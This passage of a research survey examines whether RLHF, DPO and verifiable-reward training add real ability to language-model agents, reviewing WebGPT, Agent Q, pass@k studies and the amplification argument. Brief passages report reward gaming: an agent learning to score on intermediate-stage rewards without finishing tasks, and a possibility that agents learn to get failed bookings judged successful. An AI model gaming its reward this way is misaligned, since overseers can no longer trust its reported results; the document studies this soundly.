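| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.2% | 69.2% |

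SFT alone reached between 73% and 88% of the score of the developer's own version, much as Christiano predicted in 2023. The remaining 7 to 10 points don't measure what reinforcement learning adds, because the developers used different data and the test conditions varied. Those conditions matter a lot, since the post-trained Qwen3.5 model has a public score of 69.2% but scored 49.4% in Qin's test. The SFT examples may also have come from models trained with reinforcement learning, in which case a model that imitates them would gain some of the benefits of that training indirectly.

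In another experiment, Yu and colleagues replayed successful runs by much stronger models, found the first edit after which the tests passed, and had the base models continue from just before that edit. Given 32 tries, the three models in the table found a working edit in 13%, 35% and 47% of cases. A base model can therefore quite often take the decisive step once another model has done the preceding work, though Yu and colleagues say the same models would almost never reach that point alone.

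The scores for complete tasks in METR's and Qin's comparisons are for single attempts, and allowing more attempts can reverse the order. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) tested 14 base models and their post-trained versions on three benchmarks of tool use over several turns, with up to 128 attempts per task. The post-trained models generally did much better on one attempt, but the base models overtook them in most settings as the number of attempts grew. On WebShop, an online shopping benchmark, the largest Gemma 4 base model overtook its post-trained version at about three attempts and eventually solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, against 56% for the post-trained version. The smallest Gemma 4 base model hadn't caught up with its post-trained version after 128 attempts.

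The large model's results on individual tasks explain the reversal. Over 128 attempts at each WebShop task, the base model solved none of the tasks every time and failed only 12% of them every time. Its post-trained version solved 26% every time and failed 44% every time. Post-training had made the model reliable on some tasks but unable to solve others, at least within 128 attempts. For most agent work that is an improvement, since a shopper can't place 128 orders and keep the best. The WebShop results also mean that the 5% score of GPT-4's base model is weak evidence of how many of METR's tasks it could have solved with repeated attempts.

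These comparisons are also not entirely fair. Oh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning in the post-trained models, which puts models trained to reason at length at a disadvantage. They gave the base models a scaffold with a simple prompt and a more forgiving parser for tool calls, but left it out for the post-trained models because it made them perform worse. On the tool-use benchmark BFCL, the scaffold raised the base models' average success rate on a single attempt from 5.6% to 15.6%. Rank and colleagues found that worked examples barely raised their base models' BFCL scores. A base model may therefore need a more tolerant scaffold more than a better prompt, though the two studies used different models.

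The developers of these models haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, so the 14 pairs can't separate the effect of preference training from that of the other stages. In a smaller experiment, Oh and colleagues isolated one stage by using PPO to train a model that could already follow instructions on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Success on one attempt rose from 21% to 47%, while the share of puzzles the model could solve within 128 attempts fell from 77% to 55%. However, the reward came from the game rather than from human preferences.

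## Evidence from preference signals applied to multi-step work

Raters in ordinary RLHF judge single replies, so researchers who want to know what human judgement can teach a model about long tasks have to collect it on those tasks. Some have done so, and their agents usually improved. In many of these studies, however, a program or another language model did the judging instead of people, and several of the largest gains came from searching at run time rather than from training.

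### Who judges, and what they see

Papers on preference learning for agents use different sources of information. A person can compare two whole attempts at a task, or rate each action as the agent proposes it. Alternatively, a program can check which of two attempts succeeded, and a method such as DPO can then train the model towards the successful one. Only judgements by people are human feedback. When a program decides, the information is the same as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), even though the training method was designed for preferences.

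Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four at 7:00. The agent finds the restaurant full at that time and books 7:30 instead. A program that compares the booking with the request counts this as a failure. A person who reads the whole attempt might be happy with it, or annoyed that the agent didn't ask first. A person who rates only the click on "7:30" can't tell whether the agent is about to ask for confirmation.

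A verdict on a whole attempt comes only at the end and may cover fifty actions, so the training algorithm has to determine which of them were responsible for it. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Rating each action separately avoids it, but raters then have to guess at consequences they haven't seen.

Many studies also use a language model as the judge, because it costs less than paying people. Their results are evidence about human feedback only to the extent that the model's judgments match people's.

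### People comparing finished attempts

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is an early and unusually clear case of RLHF applied to an agent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a summary of the browser's current state and issued one command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. In the main tests, it could take up to 100 actions before writing an answer supported by the passages it had quoted.

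The agent first learned by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of finished answers. They could see the quoted references but didn't judge the browsing. A reward model learned from most of these comparisons, and PPO trained the agent to increase the reward model's score, which came only at the end of each attempt.

The baseline was the same agent trained only by imitation, so the comparison isolates the preference stage. At the largest model size, raters preferred the answers of the agent trained with reinforcement learning to the baseline's 58% of the time. The researchers also sampled 64 answers from the imitation-trained agent, without further training, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred that answer to a single sample 68% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with selection was hardly better than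 selection alone.

In the Bradley-Terry formula, a preference of 58% corresponds to a reward difference of 0.32 points, and 68% to 0.75 points. Selection therefore produced more than twice as large a gain as training did from the same human judgements. Doubling the number of demonstrations raised an agent's score by about 0.13 points, so if that trend continued, matching the gain from reinforcement learning would still take about five or six times as many demonstrations. But Nakano and colleagues had at first seen a larger gap between the two agents, and much of it closed when they tuned the imitation training more carefully. This fits quite well with Christiano's argument that good imitation captures most of the benefit.

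Selection probably did better partly because 64 attempts visit many more websites, and the reward model can compare the results afterwards. But selection also multiplies the compute needed, and it suits reading web pages far better than taking actions that can't be undone.

Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. Nakano and colleagues took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since a model that only imitates people shouldn't be expected to beat them. They added that such a model could still do so by being more consistent than the people it copies.

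None of this shows that the agent got better at browsing, because raters saw a written answer, which could win by being better written. The training also gave the model far more practice at writing than at browsing. After every full attempt, the researchers added 15 short episodes in which the model answered again from the same quotations, so only one episode in 16 involved browsing. They did this because the writing phase accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward than the browsing did, despite taking many fewer steps.

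### Judging a whole conversation instead of each turn

WebGPT had no version trained on judgements of individual steps. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) compared training on judgements of single turns with training on judgements of whole conversations. They argue that raters often can't evaluate a turn on its own. For example, when a chatbot asks the user for more details, raters need to see the rest of the conversation to tell whether the question was necessary or a waste of time.

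In the paper's main test, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student with particular learning habits, such as preferring discussion to lectures. The teacher had to discover these habits and adapt to them. Despite the paper's title, the judge was Google's Gemini Ultra model, not a person.

One teacher model was trained with RLHF on single turns, where the judge compared two possible replies and considered their likely effect on the conversation. Another was trained with RLHF on comparisons of whole conversations. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred each model's conversations.

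| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against SFT | 79% | 71% |
| Whole-conversation RLHF against SFT | 84% | 90% |
| Whole-conversation against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |

A second model estimates at every point how well the conversation is likely to end, which allows training to use the final verdict to evaluate individual turns. If a reply leads to a better estimate than expected, training makes that reply more probable. Training can therefore reinforce a question that delays the lesson if it leads to a better conversation afterward.

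The researchers also tried a compromise, continuing the conversation to its end from each of the two candidate replies before judging them, so that the judge could take later turns into account. When a smaller judge model evaluated the results, this method did no better than ordinary single-turn training. The researchers think this is because such estimates go out of date as the model changes, and because comparing two replies within one conversation never shows whether a quite different conversation would have been better.

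The results favour judging whole conversations, but the test was biased towards that approach. It used the same judge and the same question as the whole-conversation models' training, while the single-turn model was trained on a modified version of the question. Lessons of 10 or 15 turns also have no commands that can fail and no definite right outcome, so they test planning more than error repair.

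### People rating single actions

The best example of human ratings of individual actions comes from METR's 2024 study of GPT-4 agents. METR collected 8,947 of these ratings and trained a reward model on them. In its most elaborate agent, GPT-4 proposed eight possible actions at every step, and the agent took the one that the reward model rated highest. GPT-4 itself was not trained on the ratings, so any improvement came from selecting among its proposals at run time.

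METR's gain from 30% to 38% also reflects better prompts and more tools, so it doesn't measure what the human ratings added.

The gain would be surprisingly small even if the reward model had produced all of it. On a task of ten independent steps, a 30% overall success rate means about 89% per step. If each of the eight proposals were good that often, independently of the others, at least one would almost always be good, and a model with a perfect judge would finish nearly every task. Real tasks are less simple, but the difference is so large that something else must have gone wrong. The eight proposals may have tended to share the same mistake, or the reward model may have failed to recognise the good one. Both are plausible, because the reward model was a fine-tuned version of the model that wrote the proposals and may have had the same blind spots.

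The method also roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used, because the reward model had to process everything too. A better test of action ratings would be to train the acting model on them and then run it without selection.

### Pairs ranked by success

Other studies use preference training with no human judgement of the attempts. In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) first trained a small model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, to imitate expert attempts at three kinds of task. The model then tried each training task once. If its score differed from the expert's, the two attempts were paired, and the higher-scoring one was treated as preferred. The scores came from the task environment, which checked, for instance, whether a purchase matched the request.

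DPO extends to whole attempts by adding up the contributions of the actions. The implied reward of an attempt $\tau$ is

$$\hat{r}(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $h_t$ is everything it had to go on at that point. Training raises this sum for the successful attempt relative to the failed one. It doesn't identify the mistake. If an agent takes nine sensible steps and then ruins the task, training discourages all ten, except for any opening steps that the successful attempt shares, which cancel out.

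The method still worked well. The table shows average scores out of 100. The ScienceWorld and ALFWorld tasks are variations the agent hadn't seen in training, such as boiling lead after learning to boil water.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat agent | WebShop (shopping) | ScienceWorld (experiments) | ALFWorld (chores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT on expert attempts | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT agent, best of 10 attempts | 63.8 | 57.6 | 69.4 |
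| Further SFT, adding its own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| PPO on the task score | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| DPO on success-ranked pairs | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Further imitation barely helped, while training on pairs that included the agent's failures added 4 to 12 points. This supports the idea that a model can learn things from its mistakes that it can't learn from successful examples. The gain comes entirely from training, because the final agent made only one attempt per task. It beat the best of ten attempts by the imitation-trained agent, chosen using the true score, which no user would have. The extra attempts helped the imitation-trained agent so little that it was probably failing in much the same way each time.

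PPO used the same task scores and did far worse than DPO. Both methods learned from checked results, so the gap doesn't show that preferences work better than checked rewards. DPO also had the expert's attempt in every pair, while PPO had to learn from the agent's own attempts. Song and colleagues blame PPO's instability, especially in ALFWorld, where the score records only whether the agent finished. More recent agents have learned well from checked rewards, so this result reflects the training methods of early 2024 more than the signal.

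Training on the pairs improved an already competent agent but couldn't produce one from an untuned model. The untuned chat model scored 17.9 on WebShop, and training it on pairs of its own attempts lowered the score to 12.5. Training it to imitate its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and adding pairs after that raised it to 51.2. Performance began to fall after the third round of practice and training, and in ALFWorld the agent was already worse after the second round than after SFT. The researchers suspect that the agent was overfitting to a small, fixed set of expert attempts.

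They also tried comparing individual actions, judging each by the final score. With the original settings, the agent's WebShop score fell to 8.3. With gentler settings it was 62.8, about where it had started. This method evidently needs a better estimate of how good each action is.

### Better estimates for single actions

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, got such estimates from tree search. At each web page, their agent proposed several actions, tried some of them out, and played each trial through to the end of the task. An action's record was the share of these trials that succeeded. The same language model that proposed the actions also ranked them by how useful they looked, and the researchers averaged the two:

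$$Q = \alpha\, Q_{\text{trials}} + (1-\alpha)\, Q_{\text{ranking}}$$

When two actions on the same page had clearly different values, they became a pair for DPO. These pairs combine a checked result with a language model's rating, again without any human preferences.

On WebShop, where tasks take about seven steps, this fine-grained signal improved the score by less than a point over ranking whole attempts by success. The gain was larger on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site where tasks averaged about 14 steps. Llama-3-70B-Instruct began with 18.6% success, and one round of SFT on 600 successful attempts raised this to 67.2%. Starting from the fine-tuned model, DPO on whole attempts reached 71.8%, and DPO on the action pairs reached 81.7%.

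The paper's summary reports the rise from 18.6% to 81.7%, but 77% of that rise came from imitating successful attempts, which brought the success rate to 67.2%. Preference training added the other 14.5 points. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, classified bookings as successful or not based on the final screen and the agent's actions. Training on these classifications can teach an agent to get failed bookings classified as successful, so part of the gain might disappear under a stricter check.

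### Separating training from search

Putta and colleagues also ran the tree search at test time on models with and without preference training, which lets readers compare the gains from search with the gains from training. All figures are success rates.

| | One attempt | With search |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, before preference training | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| WebShop, after | 38% to 42% | 50.5% |
| OpenTable, before preference training | 67.2% | 84.3% |
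| OpenTable, after | 81.7% | 95.4% |

(The range on WebShop is there because the paper gives two different figures for the model that this version improved on.)

On WebShop, training added at least 10 points when the agent made a single attempt, but only 2 points when it could search. Search would have found most of what the agent had learned anyway. On OpenTable, training still added 11 points on top of search, so training and search were much less interchangeable there.

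This is partly because the WebShop agent, after DPO on whole attempts, nearly always picked the best match on the first page of results without looking at the next page, whereas search made it try alternatives.

Search has the same limitation as WebGPT's selection, since an agent can't take back a bank transfer and try again. The search that Putta and colleagues describe also uses information about whether each trial run succeeded. If it had that information at test time, the comparison with a single attempt favors search. The left-hand column better shows what training did to the model.

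### Long reasoning trained on preferences

Like agents, reasoning models do a lot of work before anyone judges the result, and may write thousands of words before answering. Developers mostly train this reasoning on problems with checkable answers. In *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) instead trained it on about 7,500 ordinary user requests, using a reward model fitted to human preferences. The reward model scored only the final response, so the reasoning was rewarded only through the response it led to, much as WebGPT's browsing was.

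For every model trained this way, Bhaskar and colleagues trained a second model with standard RLHF that answered without reasoning first. Comparing the two isolates the effect of reasoning. They also report each model's scores just before reinforcement learning, which isolates the effect of the preference stage. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | No reasoning, after SFT | No reasoning, after RLHF | Reasoning, after SFT | Reasoning, after preference training |
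|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (average of three tests) | 18.5 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| Creative writing | 78.5 | 83.6 | 78.7 | 84.3 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 31.1 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 34.0 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 64.8 | 71.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Checkable instructions (IFBench) | 23.5 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 22.1 |

Preference training greatly raised the model's scores on chat tests, and raised them more when the model reasoned before answering. Reasoning first added about 1 point after supervised fine-tuning and about 8 points after preference training, so the model seems to have learned to use its reasoning. Its planning also changed from writing simple checklists to listing the constraints, grouping ideas by theme and revising.

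The reasoning model's knowledge hardly changed, and both versions got slightly worse at following checkable instructions. NVIDIA saw a similar loss on IFEval after its RLHF. The gains were largest on tests that resemble the reward. The same pattern held for models trained to reason only on mathematics, which scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than the models trained on preferences.

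This is good evidence that a preference reward can train long reasoning. It is weaker evidence about long tasks, because a model that is only reasoning gets no new information from its environment. It never has to deal with a failed command or a misplaced file, so these tests can't show whether it would recover from such problems and keep to its goal.

### What rewarded the agents that transferred their skills

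In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (August 2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues report the sort of improvement that people hope for from preference training. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 long office tasks with spreadsheets, documents, calendars and web browsers. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. The model also got better at software engineering, although none of the tasks involved it.

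| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Tool use across applications (Toolathlon) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Calling functions (BFCL-V4) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The reward involved no preferences. A program inspected the files and other results at the end of each attempt and computed the share of the task's criteria that the agent had met, $r_g$. For attempts that met less than half, the researchers set a minimum reward for effort, $e$:

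$$r = \begin{cases} r_g & \text{if } r_g \ge 0.5 \\ \max(r_g,\, e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent earned 0.05 of $e$ for each tool call, up to six calls, plus 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An agent that did all of this got a reward of 0.40 even if it met none of the criteria, the same as one that met four in ten. The researchers needed a reward like this because the original model rarely completed a task, so rewarding only full success would have given it almost nothing to learn from.

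The minimum rewards attempting the task, so some of the gain may be obedience rather than skill. In an earlier set of results, Toolathlon's office work category gained the most, rising from 0% to 16.5%. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that a greater tendency to start and finish tasks could explain part of that gain. This explanation is less convincing for finance and shopping, where the original model already succeeded at some tasks and scores still rose by 10 points or more.

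They also compared how the two models worked. In one task, the original model calculated a conversion rate by dividing clicks by store views, which gave rates above 100%. The trained model worked out the order of events and divided store views by clicks. The researchers saw similar differences in how well the models kept to their main goal during small repairs and whether they checked that they had finished. But the researchers concentrated on tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed, which is bound to make the trained model look more careful.

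Counts over 731 matched pairs of software attempts don't depend on that choice. The share of attempts that included a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. The trained model also repeated lookups less often and added an average of 112 lines of code instead of 416. The reward didn't specifically credit testing. The model may have learned to test because testing led to better results, or it may have picked up the habit from Kimi K2.6, another company's model, whose successful attempts it had imitated before the reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the whole procedure only once and didn't test the two stages separately, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

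An earlier version of the reward gave credit for stages partway through an attempt. The agent learned to do well on those stages instead of finishing the task, and the researchers went back to a single reward at the end. Step-by-step rewards can therefore go wrong even when a program assigns them. A human rater who rewards each action because it looks good could cause the same problem.

*Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the actions agents chose after writing out their reasoning with those they chose immediately. Both kinds of action improved during training, and the advantage of reasoning first stayed about the same. Versions from later in training were also less likely to change their action when the researchers swapped in reasoning that supported a different one. That may be a good thing, since the substituted reasoning came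 from another situation. Together, the results suggest that much of an agent's progress comes from recognising what to do next rather than thinking it through more carefully.

### Preferences against checked rewards

Mehta and colleagues describe RLVR as the standard recipe for multi-step reasoning and tool use, and published research mostly supports them. For example, in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewarded tool-using models for matching the known answer, with a small bonus for using tools. They also show how much the imitation stage matters. Before any reinforcement learning, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on real attempts that included failed steps and recoveries averaged 30% on the 2025 AIME, against 4% for the same model trained on solutions with tool calls pasted in. The two sets of examples differed in other ways too,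 but imitation can evidently teach more than error-free problem solving if the examples include mistakes.

Lang and colleagues ran a small test of whether checked rewards work better than preferences, training the same agent on the same task with each. The agent was a simulated car dealer, and its reward was the price it got for the car. One dealer trained directly on the price. Another used their preference method, learning only which of two negotiations had gone better. The dealer trained on prices averaged 58.4, and the one trained on comparisons averaged 57.1. When a model trained on a fixed set of comparisons judged the negotiations, the preference method scored 58.6 and standard RLHF scored 53.2.

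It is impressive that so little was lost, because a comparison carries much less information than a price. But the comparisons were generated from the prices with the Bradley-Terry formula, so the judge could never prefer a charming dealer who sold the car for less. The experiment shows that learning from comparisons needn't be a handicap when the judge can see the right outcome and judges by it. A person reading 40 rounds of spreadsheet work may not be able to tell whether the outcome is right, whereas a program can check the finished file. For tasks like these, being able to check the outcome is probably a bigger advantage of checked rewards than anything in the training algorithm.

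## Whether preference training adds ability or brings it out

Someone could accept every gain in these experiments and still hold that preference training taught the models nothing and only made them more likely to give answers they could already give. NVIDIA's researchers similarly guessed that RLHF helped LN-Super use its existing knowledge better. The view also has a mathematical version, a supposed proof that RLHF cannot add any ability.

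### The amplification argument

The proof starts from the RLHF objective, which is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. For any prompt $x$, exactly one model maximises it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/$\beta$). The formula follows from rewriting the objective for that prompt as

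$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The left-hand term is the same for every model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so the maximum is at $\pi^*$.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 1% of the time, and the right answer scores 1 point higher than every wrong one. A $\beta$ of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^5$, or about 148. The odds go from 1 to 99 up to 148 to 99, which is a probability of about 60%. With $\beta$ at 1 the probability would be under 3%, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 it would be over 99%.

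Ideal preference training multiplies the probability the starting model gives each answer, so it can make a 1% answer much more likely but can't produce an answer whose starting probability is zero. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) states as a corollary that RLHF doesn't give a model reasoning abilities beyond those of its base model. The paper defines a model as able to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero.

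The formula and the point about zero are both correct. The argument also assumes, with much less support, that real training reaches the result the formula gives, and that any nonzero probability of the right answer counts as having the ability. Even if both assumptions held, the argument would cover only what changes during RLHF. The model that enters RLHF has normally been through SFT and may have learned something there.

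### Where real training departs from the formula

PPO has to approach the ideal model by sampling answers and adjusting their probabilities. If the right answer has a one-in-a-million chance and scores 3 points higher than any other, the formula with $\beta$ at 0.2 raises its probability to 77%. But even 100,000 samples for that one prompt would have only about a 10% chance of including the answer. PPO can't directly reward an answer that never comes up, so real training would probably raise its probability far less than the formula does.

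Preference training can also have effects that the formula doesn't describe. The formula sets the probabilities for each prompt separately, while a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Training a model to check its units in physics problems might make it check them in chemistry problems too, even if it never saw any chemistry in training. These side effects can be helpful or harmful, and they may not match the ideal solution for the new prompts.

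DPO has the same ideal solution but departs from it in another way, because it usually learns from a fixed set of comparisons. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a fixed set is unlikely to cover enough possible answers when the model is large. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO can then move probability to answers outside the starting model's range. RLHF avoids this, at least in theory, because it computes its penalty on answers the model is currently writing. The paper treats the difference as a weakness of DPO, since nothing ensures that the new answers are good. Still, the claim that preference training only reweights answers the starting model could already give is less secure for DPO than for RLHF.

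Lv and colleagues' definition of ability is a bigger problem. Language models give almost every text some probability, so under this definition nearly every model, even one with random parameters, has the capacity to answer nearly every question. The corollary is then true but rules nothing out.

Some sampling settings do reduce the probability of a right answer to zero. Top-p, a common one, discards the least likely tokens at each step, so a right answer that needs one of those tokens can't be produced. But that limit comes from the sampling program, and changing the setting removes it.

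### A plan with twenty steps

The difference between "almost never" and "never" matters most for long tasks. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. The whole plan then succeeds about once in a million attempts. Now suppose training adds 0.59 points of reward for each correct step, with $\beta$ at 0.2. Under the formula, the odds of getting each step right rise from even to 19 to 1, a 95% chance, and the plan succeeds 36% of the time.

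Each step's chance of success has less than doubled, but the whole plan is now about 376,000 times as likely to succeed. Someone would have needed roughly 700,000 attempts before training to have at least an even chance of one success, and needs only two afterwards. This is still reweighting, which is consistent with the amplification argument, but it expands what the model can do in practice, since few people could make 700,000 attempts.

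The claim of "no new ability" holds only for individual steps. Reweighting works only on steps that the model already takes some of the time. It can't supply a fact that the model never learned, or a proof technique that it never uses and couldn't assemble from things it does use. This limit is real, but much looser than the corollary suggests.

The example also depends on rewarding each step. If the reward came only when the whole plan succeeded, there would be almost no successes to reinforce. Training could start with shorter plans, since a five-step plan would succeed about 3% of the time, and lengthen them as the model improved. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar case for RLVR. It argues that the problems that most need new reasoning are the ones with no correct attempts to learn from, and proposes a curriculum to extend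 what the model can solve.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested the multi-step idea directly. They invented puzzles based on four algebraic systems, such as a cipher machine whose rotor settings add together letter by letter. They used RLVR to train models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

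As the arithmetic implies, practice on single steps made longer tasks possible. Before training, the models failed some of the chains in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of these chains at least once in eight attempts, with an average success rate of about 60% on the ones they solved. The product of the single-step accuracies also predicted success on whole chains fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

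The result doesn't show that the chains were impossible beforehand. In Wang and colleagues' own example, a five-step chain with a 30% success rate per step succeeds 0.24% of the time, so about a quarter of tests with 128 attempts would produce at least one success. Some of the original failures may also have been formatting errors, because only exact matches counted as correct. Alongside these gains, the Llama and Gemma models got noticeably worse at some operations they had already mastered.

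### What many attempts reveal

Most of the evidence on real problems comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and nearly all of it concerns RLVR. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

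They also followed a smaller model through training. Its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of those problems it could solve within 256 attempts kept falling.

The base models had no worked examples in the maths tests, so the comparison was, if anything, unfair to them. Lucky guesses don't explain much of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest school problems it solved and found valid reasoning for 24 out of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by chance, showed the same pattern. The researchers also kept to feasible numbers of attempts, such as 128 and 1,024.

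They also checked whether the trained model had found new ways of reasoning. It apparently hadn't, since the base model assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked only two problems. With distillation, however, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Imitating a stronger model can evidently teach a model methods that it wouldn't find by practising on its own.

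An older study seems to conflict with this finding. In 2024, Havrilla and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on school maths problems and found that reinforcement learning improved both measures. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with SFT stopped after two or four passes through the examples.

| | One attempt | Best of 96 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, two passes | 36% | 76% |
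| SFT, four passes | 41% | 72% |
| PPO after two passes of SFT | 43% | 80% |
| PPO after four passes of SFT | 44% | 77% |

PPO raised the score over 96 attempts by 4 or 5 points, so it didn't narrow the range of problems the model could solve. But the longer SFT had already lowered that score by 4 points, and stopping SFT early would have given most of the gain that PPO added to the four-pass model. Havrilla and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning didn't find solutions much beyond those the model could find after light SFT. PPO could still improve both measures at once, which further SFT couldn't, probably because the model kept generating varied solutions to train on instead of training repeatedly on the same ones.

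### When reinforcement learning widens reach

It is hard to say whether a skill is new to a commercial base model, because nobody knows exactly what the model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training tiny models, with 100 million parameters, from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. Before reinforcement learning began, the models were trained only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. A solution counted as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

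On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's score on a single attempt but never its score over 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised the score over 128 attempts by up to 42% if the training problems were well chosen. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, also improved results on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model could almost never solve.

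Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds real ability only if the original training left room for improvement and the practice problems are difficult but still within the model's reach. They suggest that Yue and colleagues saw no gain because base models are already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from very small models doing artificial arithmetic, and Yue and colleagues' tests included competition problems that were hard for the models.

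Another experiment in the same study supports the idea that reinforcement learning needs some existing ability to build on. The researchers varied how much of the base model's training data consisted of simple problems in an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. When the share was 0.1% or less, reinforcement learning couldn't transfer the model's skills to the new setting, but at 1% it could, even for problems with 20 operations.

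### Replies from 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may have learned something new even if its score over many attempts falls. RLVR typically samples about eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate on that problem is probably around 1 in 8, and 256 attempts would then almost certainly include a success. More practice on the problem can barely raise the chance of success in 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so cause it to fail on other problems.

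Their own training run fits this account. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two hard maths tests barely moved, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, it solved more of the problems on difficult tests within 256 attempts than the base model did.

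A model can learn from failures alone because training makes the failed answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. Most of these problems probably weren't impossible for the model, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail eight times in a row about two thirds of the time. They may have been much like the difficult but reachable problems in the arithmetic experiment.

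Chen and colleagues also report that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, although more problems changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some of these changes must be due to luck, since a model with a 0.3% success rate has nearly an even chance of failing 256 times in a row. The experiment with selected problems is better evidence because it changed the overall score.

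*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting which problems a model gained and which it lost. An overall score doesn't show whether training found new solutions, made reliable ones more reliable, or preserved rare ones. The number of problems gained or lost also depends on the test conditions. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), RLVR lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score over 256 attempts from 51.2% to 48.3%, while a 4-billion-parameter model's score went from 63.3% to 64.2%. The larger model ran past the length limit in 21.6% of its attempts before training and 1.2% afterwards. Its steady score may therefore reflect learning to finish in time more than reasoning.

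Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, limited both the number of attempts an agent could make and the number of searches in each attempt. The limit on searches matters because some questions need two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first find out who the director is and then look up that person's nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts can't make up for the missing second search.

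In one experiment, a small model that could already follow instructions was trained on 200 questions, either by reinforcement learning on correct answers or by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example searches. The test was 100 questions that needed searches in sequence, with up to 64 attempts at each. The original model solved 77, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81, and the model trained by SFT solved 73.

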